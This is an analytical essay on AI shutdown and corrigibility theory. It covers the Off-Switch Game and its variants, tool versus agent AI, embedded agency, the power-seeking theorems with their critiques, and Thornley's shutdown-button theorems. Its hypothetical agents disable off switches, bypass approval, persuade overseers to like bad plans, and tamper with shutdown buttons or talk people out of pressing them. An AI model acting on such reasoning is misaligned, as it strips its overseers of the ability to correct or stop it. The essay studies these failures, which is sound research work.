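Acting is still worth 2, so the robot stops deferring once *e* exceeds 0.4, which is also the probability that the plan is bad. The two numbers match whenever the probability *p* that the plan is good is at least a half. Acting is then worth 20*p* − 10 and waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e*, so the robot waits as long as *e* is less than 1 − *p*, meaning that it thinks Alice is less likely to be wrong than the robot itself is.

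It is often sensible for a robot to stop asking Alice for approval when she is more likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. But the robot has to estimate both its own chance of being wrong and Alice's. If it is 99% sure that a terrible plan is good, it will stop asking once it thinks Alice errs more than 1% of the time.

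The kind of mistakes she makes also matters a lot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a human who errs mainly when little is at stake, which is generous to humans and wouldn't describe the toddler. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls that assumption typically unrealistic and works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. In the ±10 example, if Alice approves bad plans with probability *e* but never rejects good ones, waiting is worth 6 − 4*e*, which never falls below 2. The robot therefore has no reason to disable its switch even at *e* = 1, when she approves everything and the switch protects nobody.

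One possible fix is to make the robot less sure of itself, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an underconfident robot is ineffective. They also note that in their game, Alice's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot that could learn about U another way might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

### What kind of robot the proof needs

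In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) identifies three assumptions behind the result. The robot must maximise expected utility. It must be certain that it will update by *conditionalization*, meaning that when it learns something, its new probabilities will be its old ones conditional on what it learned. And it must have perfect access to Alice's actual preferences.

The first two assumptions come from a theorem that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare to their own. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain conditions, an agent never expects to do worse by getting free information before it chooses. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may not satisfy those conditions. Neth thinks people might want such AI systems, since many people are averse to risk.

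A simple risk-averse rule starts from the worst outcome and multiplies each possible improvement by the *square* of its probability. Suppose Alice is wrong 30% of the time. Waiting then leads to +10 with probability 0.42, to 0 with probability 0.46 and to −10 with probability 0.12:

Expected utility: 0.42 × 10 + 0.12 × (−10) = 3

Risk-averse rule: −10 + 0.88² × 10 + 0.42² × 10 = −0.49

The ordinary robot asks Alice. The cautious robot switches itself off, because that is worth 0. It avoids asking her because it knows her approval would persuade it to go ahead, and she might be wrong.

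This failure can occur only if Alice sometimes makes mistakes. If she never does, waiting is as good as acting when the plan is good and better when it is bad, so the cautious robot waits too. In this simple game, Neth's objection about expected utility therefore works only when combined with his objection about access to preferences. The cautious robot also fails in a fairly harmless way, by refusing to work.

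Conditionalization can fail because exact updating takes too much computation, or because a machine malfunctions. Suppose a robot is 99% sure its plan is good, and it can either act at once or first listen to Alice, who is infallible, and then decide for itself. Acting at once is worth 9.8, and listening first is worth 9.9. If there is a probability *m* that the robot updates wrongly and does the opposite of what Alice said, listening is worth only 9.9 − 10*m*, so the robot prefers not to listen once *m* exceeds 1%. A mechanical switch avoids this problem because it works without the robot updating on anything.

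Neth's main example concerns access to preferences. Rob, a digital assistant, is thinking of booking Alice an expensive hotel. It considers every value from −10 to 90 equally likely, so booking is worth 40 on average. If it asks, there is a 90% chance that she approves, in which case the hotel is worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 40.5. Now suppose her answer is misleading with probability *e*:

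Asking: 0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 45 + 0.1 × *e* × (−5) = 40.5 − 41*e*

Once the error rate *e* exceeds about 1.2%, Rob books the hotel without asking. People mumble, lie about what they want and deceive themselves, so a rate that high seems plausible.

Good's theorem still holds here, because learning from Alice is different from deferring to her. If *e* is 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, while listening to her but staying free to ignore her is worth exactly 40, because Rob will book the hotel whatever she says.

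Neth accepts that a robot as confident as Rob should book the hotel if its initial beliefs are reasonable. But the game was meant to spare designers from specifying exactly what people want, and now they have to get Rob's initial beliefs about those wants right instead. If they fail, a confident system might carry out a plan that stops climate change but turns the sky orange forever. Neth's argument shows that deference isn't guaranteed, but he doesn't estimate how often systems would refuse to defer.

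### What each side knows

So far, Alice has known everything relevant about the plan. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an assistant has code that will delete files on Alice's computer. Only Alice knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

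| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, Alice's answer depends only on her version. On 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so she refuses. On 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she approves. The average over the four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Alice still refuses on 1.0 and approves on 2.0, and the average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the best they can do, so the assistant bypasses Alice half the time even though she makes no mistakes and it has exactly the same goals.

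Anyone who pictures this scene will wonder why the assistant doesn't tell Alice which code it has. The game doesn't allow it to. If it could, Alice would approve legacy code on 1.0 and modern code on 2.0, the average payoff would rise to 2, and always asking would be best. Garber and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the assistant can communicate everything it has seen. But partial improvements in what Alice knows can reduce her control. In a variant with three versions, the assistant always asks when Alice knows only the first digit of her version number. When she knows the full number, it runs one of the two types of code without asking, and their average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

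*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot about to grab an item from a high shelf. The grab is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is about to give way. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a bad bracket, so she values the grab at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve it. The robot's sensors show that the bracket is failing. But asking carries a penalty of 100 and the robot expects her to approve anyway, so it grabs the item without asking and most likely brings the whole stack down into the aisle.

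Tong concludes that both sides must understand a question as a warning. If they did, the operator would stop the robot. The robot cannot simply leave the shelf alone, because its list of actions contains only "play" and "ask". Leaving the item might be wrong if the operator cared about speed above all, but the robot cannot compare that option with the other two. Tong takes "play" and "ask" from *The Oversight Game* (2025), in which an AI learns over many steps when to ask. The robot in the original game could also switch itself off.

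### An AI that only gives advice

Another way to keep people in charge is to build a system that recommends actions but never carries them out. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the institute, which later became MIRI, for neglecting this idea. He wrote that a *tool* calculates which action A would maximise a parameter P, based on existing data D, and then shows the user the result. An *agent* does the same calculation and then carries out A. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. Nothing in the program rewards it for getting the driver to take a particular route, so it has no incentive to trick the driver.

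Karnofsky had already discussed the idea in 2011 emails with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). He sketched the tool as a program of a few lines that turns the user's request into a scoring function. For every possible action, the program predicts the outcome from a fixed set of data, scores that outcome, and stores the best action so far. It then reports the action with the highest score. Karnofsky asked Tallinn which of these functions he was worried about.

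Tallinn singled out the prediction function, calling it "a rug" that all the potential issues were swept under. He said a program that could predict the results of any action would need to be extremely capable, and he asked what would stop it from doing harm while it worked out an answer. For example, what would it do if someone asked it a very hard question, such as whether P equals NP? Karnofsky replied that people can imagine the consequences of an action without performing it, and he saw no reason why a calculation on fixed data would start interfering with the world.

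Tallinn also thought it would be trivial to turn the tool into an agent. Someone could write a loop that repeatedly asks it what data to send over the internet to achieve some goal, then sends that data. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably work, but he was more worried about a person using the tool to take over the world.

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered for the institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, going through the program line by line. The program cannot check every possible action, because there are far too many. Even for a Rubik's Cube, researchers took thirty years to get an algorithm that solves any position in at most 20 moves. A planner for the real world would need shortcuts, and its recommendations would depend on them. Yudkowsky counted four components that he called "magical" because nobody had yet said how they would work: understanding what the user wants, predicting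 outcomes, searching for plans and explaining the results.

He borrowed an example from a commenter to show how the explanation could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient commits suicide, so the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing.

The letter A here could stand for a treatment or for the act of telling the patient something. Google Maps scores a route by how long it would take to drive, without considering how the driver will react to seeing it. A program that scores its own announcements by their effects is an agent that can act only through a screen. Karnofsky answered this well in a comment on Yudkowsky's post, where he specified that a fixed procedure should print the plan and answer questions about it, without trying to maximise anything. A tool like that would not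 choose its words for their effect on the patient. Yudkowsky doubted that people could understand a superhuman plan presented this way. He expected them to ask for plans that are easy to understand, which would make the explanation part of what the program maximises.

Karnofsky's strongest argument was that a team relying on proving its AI safe in advance has to get the proof, the definitions and the values right the first time, whereas people using a tool can look at a plan, reject it and change the settings. He put the chance of disaster with the first approach at over 90%, even if a hundred experts had checked the work. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could know that figure, but he accepted that such a tool might turn out to be the best solution. He mainly denied that this was obvious or that it would make the institute's skills unnecessary.

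The AI agents of 2026 provide evidence for both sides. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can propose each action and wait for approval, so the separate step that Karnofsky described exists. But people often turn it off. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports figures from an Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an automated check would by default replace the user's approval in Claude Code on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did in the company's tests.

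Karnofsky expected people to hand over more control as a system proved reliable. Yudkowsky predicted that people would drop the human step wherever it wasn't worth keeping, as they had with factory robots and automated trading. Both seem to be happening, and Tallinn was right that the loop is easy to add. But all three were discussing a program in which somebody had written down P. Developers train current systems instead, and Neth notes that nothing in their architecture obviously corresponds to a rule like maximising expected utility. A user can still see what such a system proposes, but can't look in the code to find out what, if anything, it maximises.

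The same newsletter reports that users approve 93% of requests. The Off-Switch Game shows why the approval rate alone doesn't tell us whether asking for approval is useful. Suppose 93% of proposed actions are worth +10 and 7% are worth −10. Acting without asking is then worth 8.6 on average. If users reject exactly the bad 7%, asking is worth 9.3. If they reject 7% at random, asking is worth about 8.0, which is less than acting without asking.

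### Where the agent ends

Both the robot's choice and the tool's search use argmax, which requires a function from actions to results. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that this treats the agent as standing outside the world. The paper illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about his own brain. Emmy, by contrast, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same stuff, and her choice is another fact about it.

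The best-known formal model of Alexei is AIXI, an idealised learner designed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. This takes more computation than any computer could perform, so AIXI cannot be part of any environment it considers. In Yudkowsky's example, AIXI may drop an anvil on its own head because it assumes a boundary between itself and the world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) tries to turn such criticisms into theorems, using a variant of AIXI that also predicts its own actions.

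Emmy's position also creates problems for the notation. If she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take one action, the other has probability zero, and calculating its expected utility by conditioning requires dividing by zero. The corrigibility formula has the same problem when a button press is certain. If Emmy has an exact copy, it is also unclear whether she is choosing for one of them or for both. Demski and Garrabrant describe these as open problems and do not offer a replacement for argmax.

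The boundary is harmless for a chess program, since no move on the board can damage the computer. It matters more in the Off-Switch Game, because U is a fixed number in the formula, but in the world it depends on Alice's preferences, which the robot may be able to change. Neth mentions this possibility and sets it aside. Suppose the robot can word its proposal so persuasively that Alice comes to like the bad plan, and its value to her rises from −10 to +5. Waiting is now worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 instead of 6. The robot gains 2 points by changing what she wants, even though it leaves the switch alone, asks permission every time and obeys the answer.

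## Do the power-seeking theorems prove what is claimed from them?

The coffee robot resists shutdown because it can't deliver coffee once it is switched off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a much broader claim, the *instrumental convergence thesis*. He argued that intelligent agents are likely to try to stay switched on, acquire resources and keep their goals unchanged, because these means help with almost any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of this claim into theorems. The paper was meant to clarify disputes like the public one between Russell and LeCun, in which sceptics suspected the other side of projecting human drives onto machines. It proved that in many simple environments, most goals give a patient agent a reason to avoid shutdown. How much this implies about real AI systems depends largely on what "most" means.

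### Two rooms and a shutdown state

The theorems concern a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a finite set of states, the actions available in them, and the probability that each action leads to each state. A *reward function* gives every state a number of points, which the agent collects at each step it spends there. A *discount rate*, γ, sets how much later points count. If γ is 0.9, a point collected one step from now counts as 0.9 points. An *optimal policy* earns the highest possible total.

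The main example has eight states. From the starting state, the agent can go left, go right or shut down, and it can never undo this choice. Left and right each lead through a doorway into a room with two spots. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay at either spot indefinitely. In the left-hand room, it can stay at only one of them and can visit the other at most every second step.

Suppose one of the eight states is worth 1 point and the others are worth nothing, and the agent is perfectly patient, so it cares only about its long-run average reward. If the point is on the shutdown state, the agent shuts down. If it is on either of the two spots in the left-hand room, the agent goes left, and if it is on either of the two in the right-hand room, the agent goes right. If it is on the starting state or in a doorway, the agent passes through at most briefly, so all its choices tie. Of the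 eight placements, one therefore favours shutdown, four favour staying on, and three favour neither.

Turner and colleagues define "most" by this kind of vote. Each possible way of shuffling a reward function's values among the states, or *permutation*, counts as one vote. An option is better for most reward functions if it gets at least as many votes as the alternative, whatever the starting values. For a perfectly patient agent, shutdown can never win such a vote against everything else if there is at least one other state where the agent can rest.

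They define the power of a state *s* as follows:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

V\* is the most reward the agent could collect starting from *s*. R(*s*) is the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent can no longer influence. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average value of one such number. Either spot in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average value of the larger of two. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve many different goals, which need not involve power over anybody.

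The definition of power does not imply that agents must seek it. In another example from the paper, going north keeps three final states within reach, while going north-east keeps only two. North has more power (3/4 against 2/3), but north-east reaches its two states more directly, so with random rewards north-east is the better move two times out of three.

### Dreamland

A simple count gives a feel for the shutdown result. Assume that the agent is perfectly patient, that no two states are worth the same, and that rewards are *exchangeable*, meaning that every permutation is equally likely. Ignore the option of alternating between the two spots on the left. The agent then has four places to rest, including shutdown, and each is equally likely to be the best. Shutdown is therefore best 1 time in 4. (If we include the alternating option and the rewards are independent and uniform, this falls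 to about 23.5%.)

The philosopher David Thorstad has raised three objections to using such results as evidence that AI will be catastrophic, though he does not dispute the proofs in any of them. For one objection, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, and each state corresponds to some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

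Suppose Dreamland has 27 states and the agent can rest in any of them. There are now 30 resting places, and the best one is in Dreamland 27 times in 30. The reasoning that implied agents would avoid shutdown now implies that 90% of them would voluntarily retire to Dreamland.

The mathematics is the same in both cases, but we used a different number of states to represent a machine that is out of action. Applying the result to the world therefore requires an assumption that the proof does not support, namely that each state in the model stands for something a real agent is as likely to value as any other.

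Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, we could remove the danger by telling them about it. If they wouldn't, because a sophisticated agent would see that all the Dreamland states are much alike, then we can't conclude much from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

A defender can reasonably accept the second option. An agent that cares about 14 sheep but not 15 is possible, but it would be odd to treat it as no less likely than an agent that finds all sheep-counting equally dull. If we merge the 27 states into one, shutdown is again best 1 time in 4. But the same treatment might apply to the other resting places:

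| How we divide up the final states | How often "out of action" is best |
|---|---|
| Three resting places and one shutdown state | 1 in 4 |
| Left room, right room and shutdown | 1 in 3 |
| On and off | 1 in 2 |
| Three resting places and 27 Dreamland states | 27 in 30 |

To choose a row, we need to know which differences a real agent would care about. It seems plausible that an active machine can bring about a greater number of importantly different outcomes than an inactive one, and this is probably why the original example is persuasive. But that is a claim about the world, and it needs its own defence.

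Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example raises a similar issue. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a "game over" state that shows the final position, so there are many such states. The theorem implies that most reward functions favour avoiding *immediate* death, but some of these may favour dying later and ending in a different "game over" state.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) offers another answer to Dreamland, comparing options by the range of outcomes they make available instead of counting states. One option gives at least as much power as another if the agent could achieve everything under the first that it could under the second. Tarsney suggests that, with some idealisation, staying alive gives an agent at least as much power as dying, because a living agent can always do nothing and get the outcome that would have followed its death.

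In the two-room example this condition fails, because an agent that enters a room can never shut down afterwards. A real machine could often shut down later. Suppose the agent can enter Dreamland whenever it likes. Staying out leaves all 30 resting places open, while going in leaves 27. Staying out is never worse for a patient agent that cares only about where it ends up, however large we make Dreamland. But the incentive to stay out is fairly weak. For 27 goals in 30, the agent loses nothing by going in at once, and an agent that cares about obeying a shutdown order might prefer to.

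The shutdown result also depends on the agent's patience, which Thorstad's summary of the theorems overlooks. He writes that going left beats or ties with shutdown at every discount rate, but Turner and colleagues prove their shutdown result only for agents that maximise their long-run average reward. Suppose every state is worth 1 point except one bad state, which is worth nothing, and the agent discounts the future even slightly. Going left is better if the bad state is shutdown, but shutting down is better if the bad state is the left-hand doorway or the resting place behind it. Shutdown is therefore better in at least twice as many cases as going left. This slip doesn't affect Thorstad's objections, since Dreamland works for patient agents as well.

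### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

Thorstad also objects that the theorems support the wrong premise. The argument for catastrophe needs what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue some means so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The theorems instead concern whether an agent would avoid being switched off. Avoiding shutdown matters if somebody replies that we could always unplug an AI that was trying to take over, but it doesn't show that an AI would try to take over.

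The argument has two gaps. First, something can be useful to an agent without being worth pursuing. Thorstad would find money useful for many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Second, an agent may pursue something only up to a point. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, which is a modest form of power-seeking.

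Turner and colleagues try to bridge these gaps with what they call a conjecture, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They also say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others, and they warn that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI will seek power. Thorstad's objection is therefore strong against anyone who cites the theorems as proof of catastrophe, but Turner and colleagues don't make that claim.

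Tarsney gives a good example of power that harms nobody. Some friends are ordering a pizza, and all are so meek that they would go along with any topping anyone suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza, in the sense that each could bring about any possible order. Power becomes a contest only when people want different things and won't give way. Tarsney thinks an agent seeking power would then also tend to disempower others to some extent, but he leaves the formal question open.

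### Would a real agent have a shuffled goal?

Thorstad's remaining objection is to the votes themselves. He imagines an agent that values shutdown at 3, each spot in the left-hand room at 2, each spot in the right-hand room at 1 and everything else at 0. This agent shuts down. Swapping the values of shutdown and one right-hand spot gives an agent that goes right instead. But the original agent acts on the values it has, and it is unclear why the swapped ones should matter.

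One possible reason is that the agent could easily have ended up with the swapped values. Thorstad tests this idea on himself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. These four values have 24 permutations, and in 18 of them the best option is a crime. Nobody would infer that Thorstad had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make him more likely to become one.

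Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They note that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But it may be hard, they write, to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Their model contains no training process, so it cannot be used to estimate how often designers would succeed.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider every goal that would have made the agent behave as it did in training, and assume the agent ends up with one of these at random. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. An agent that wants the coin and an agent that wants to reach the end behave identically until somebody moves the coin. In an earlier experiment, the trained agent ignored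 the moved coin and ran to the end.

Suppose a trained agent faces an entirely new situation, where it can shut down or go on to other new states, and its goal makes shutdown the best choice. Krakovna and Kramar swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a new state that the agent could keep revisiting. The resulting goal makes the agent avoid shutdown, and it fits the training data just as well because the swap affects only states the agent never saw in training. If there are *n* new states the agent could keep revisiting, each goal that favours shutdown corresponds to *n* different goals that don't, so at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. For *n* = 3, this is 3/4, which matches the earlier count.

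In this model, shutdown gives its reward only once, whereas other states can give theirs repeatedly. With γ at 0.9, a state worth 1 point per step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points in total, so shutdown would have to be worth more than 10 to be the better choice. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative. If a robot instead lost 1 point at every step, it would lose 10 points by staying on and only 1 by shutting down, so it would shut down at once. They state this assumption explicitly, along with the random choice of goal and the complete separation between training and the new situation.

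The result partly answers Thorstad, because it covers agents whose training has shaped their goals. But it still treats whatever training left open as a random draw, so Dreamland would affect this count in the same way. CoinRun shows that a trained agent can learn the wrong goal, but the goal it learned was far from random, because reaching the end of the level had always coincided with getting the coin in training.

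Thorstad expects capable systems with broad training to generalise much better than that. As evidence, he reports asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but it is much weaker evidence about what an agent would do if it could carry the plan out. We can't learn from either the game or the conversation how closely the goals of advanced systems will resemble random draws.

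### What if we grant that goals are random?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that goals are random and asks what would follow. He imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. If her only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire the world's resources would delay the delivery.

Unlike Turner and colleagues, Gallow lets Sia care about how things come about. In the two-room model, points depend only on the agent's state, so the agent can't value having obeyed an order. If Sia can have desires about everything her choice would change, random desires are equally likely to favour either act in a one-off choice between two. Turner had conceded in an online discussion that randomly chosen goals about the whole history of the universe might not produce any convergence.

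But some convergence returns when one choice leads to others. Suppose Sia is offered ten prizes, one a day, and taking one ends the game. If her desires for them are independent draws from the same distribution, she takes the first only 1 time in 10, when she wants it more than the other nine. This is the same effect that made shutdown best 1 time in 4, so Gallow's more permissive model supports the idea that agents tend to keep their options open.

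Gallow denies that this bias towards options amounts to a drive for survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1-in-6 chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. If her desires are random and all else is equal, she is more likely to play, because playing may lead to more choices later. He also doubts that the bias makes her likely to eliminate people, because other people tend to create decisions for her to make.

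Gallow finds two other biases. Sia tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance, which may count against improving her own mind, since she can't foresee what she would choose afterwards. She also tends to preserve her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them and end up with *a*. If her desires for the three possible results are independent draws from the same distribution, keeping her desires is best 2 times in 3. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even this bias, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

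Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is "mostly false". Tarsney is more sympathetic in his reply to Gallow and to Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose an option that strictly expands the range of outcomes it can bring about. But he calls such options rare, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others.

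He also proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what such agents will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is easy to please likes three of the outcomes (utility 1) and dislikes one (utility 0), while an agent that is hard to please likes only one:

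| | Rule out one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent would rather rule out the outcome it dislikes, and the second would rather make the one it likes more likely. We can't say which option gives an agent more power without knowing something about its goals.

This problem largely disappears if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with nearly any goal would do better to seek such power, unless it already expects to do very well or the attempt would require large sacrifices. In a world with many powerful parties, where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life, Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from convergence. So even if future systems had random goals, which Tarsney does not claim,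 a prediction of catastrophe would depend on what opportunities they will have.

### Turner's later view

Turner has since made a different criticism of his first paper, that it wrongly treated reward as what a trained agent tries to get. Developers use reward to shape an agent's behaviour, but the agent may not learn to pursue reward and may behave far from optimally.

A critic had raised a related problem online years earlier, arguing that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. In the critic's view, the best policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, so it tells us little about systems that people can build. Turner defended his model as a simplification of the kind physicists use. The critic replied that it was so extreme that it changed the behavior it was supposed to describe. Turner later wrote that the critic had been right and that he had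 made his work much less useful by not listening. He still thinks the theorems show something interesting about the goals that an agent uses in its own planning.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) had also removed the assumption of optimality. It showed that the main results need only a decision procedure that is *retargetable*, meaning roughly that changing its goal, or some other setting, can redirect its choices. This condition covers many agents that learn or choose imperfectly, and Turner considers it more applicable to realistic training. But the theorems still count each permutation equally, so anyone who uses them to predict what an AI will do has to say how likely training is to produce each goal.

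## What does formal notation catch that a story misses?

Thornley asks what follows from the structure of an agent's preferences, whatever the agent wants, so his argument doesn't depend on which goals training produces. His *shutdown problem* keeps the core of the 2015 button problem: the agent should shut down when the button is pressed, leave the button alone and otherwise be competent. Thornley proves that agents satisfying a short list of sensible-sounding conditions will often tamper with the button. A story can easily describe a helpful robot that meets all three requirements, but that robot must violate at least one of the conditions, and a reader would have no reason to ask which.

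### Three theorems about a button

Suppose a robot thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will press its shutdown button. It can leave the button alone, cut the chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. According to Thornley's First Theorem, a robot that prefers to keep running will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers to shut down will reliably try to cause one. The main step in the proof uses a condition called Better Chances. If an agent prefers one result to another, it also prefers a higher chance of the preferred result. So a robot that prefers to keep running will prefer a 10% chance of a press to a 50% chance.

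The theorem has six conditions, and most are hard to give up. For example, an agent that violated Better Chances would hardly be acting sensibly. The natural one to give up is the condition that the agent doesn't mind tampering with the button in itself. Designers could train the agent to mind, but Thornley doubts that they could ever be confident in the result, because an agent trained not to block someone's path to the button may have learned to avoid only that. It might still build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one.

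An agent with no preference about the button would have no reason to tamper with it. The Second Theorem shows why such agents are hard to find. If an agent lacks a preference between X and Y, then anything it prefers to X it also prefers to Y, and anything it ranks below X it also ranks below Y. This result requires three conditions. First, the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available (Armstrong's correction term violates this condition). Second, its preferences are *transitive*, meaning that if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. Third, its preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

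Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. It can have a short run, which ends when someone presses the button, or a long one, and in either it finds between 0 and 5 facts. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Suppose it has no preference between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long run:

1. By completeness, it is indifferent between them.
2. It prefers 3 facts in a long run to 2 in a long run.
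3. By transitivity, it prefers 3 facts in a long run to 3 in a short run.

So in the last comparison, the agent prefers that nobody press the button. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to tamper with the button.

This theorem draws attention to completeness. Someone torn between careers in law and music may still be torn after the law firm offers another £100 a year. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. Unlike indifference, a preferential gap can remain after one option improves slightly, so an agent with such gaps between short and long runs could want more facts without preferring either length.

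The Third Theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence the button later, so the time that tampering takes may not deter it. A useful fact-finder should be willing to pass up 50 facts today for 101 tomorrow. If it also sees no difference between shutting down tomorrow and finding nothing tomorrow before shutting down, it will sacrifice all 50 of today's facts to prevent a shutdown tomorrow, provided this lets it find the 101. A designer could make the agent impatient, but then it would be less useful. Giving up completeness would avoid this theorem too.

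Cullen and colleagues have since trained simple agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes a drawback of this approach. In one small game with two coins, the agent has two moves but can press a button to get three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. An agent that is neutral about length presses it only half the time, and that wouldn't change even if the extra moves were worth a thousand coins.

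### A courier and a circle of preferences

Indifference to shutdown also conflicts with another thing designers want. The forum post *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows this with an example of a war between Northland and Southland. An agent wants to profit by betting on the winner, and its designers want it to be indifferent to who wins. It must send its bet by courier to one of the countries. The courier is an eloquent pacifist who urges the local king to surrender, so the country he visits has only a 10% chance of winning. He also charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits.

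| Courier visits | Bet on | Value if Northland wins | Value if Southland wins | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

The post imposes two conditions. Under *sane bets*, if two actions give Northland the same chance of winning, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected value. Under *weak indifference*, if one action is better whoever wins, the agent prefers it, so the agent never gives up value to influence the war.

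The agent prefers the second row to the first by sane bets, and the third to the second by weak indifference, because 0 is greater than −0.1 and 1 is greater than 0.9. It then prefers the fourth row to the third by sane bets, and the first to the fourth by weak indifference, so its preferences are circular. Each comparison seems reasonable by itself, and someone telling the story would probably stop after one or two.

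An agent that always treats the two results as equally likely shows the problem with keeping weak indifference. It values the first and third rows at 0.5 and the others at 0.4, so it chooses a bet worth 0.1 when it could have had one worth 0.8. The 2015 corrigibility agent has a similar fault. According to the post, it would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses its button and destroys a million if somebody does, even when a press is very likely.

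A commenter instead used a story to expose a fault in the sane bets condition. Suppose an AI has to make people more intelligent. It can run careful studies, or release a virus that works faster and also makes everyone love the AI. Nobody will press the shutdown button in either case, so the condition requires the AI to choose the virus. The proof is still valid, but "the same probability of shutdown" covers both people who are satisfied and people whose wishes the AI has rewritten.

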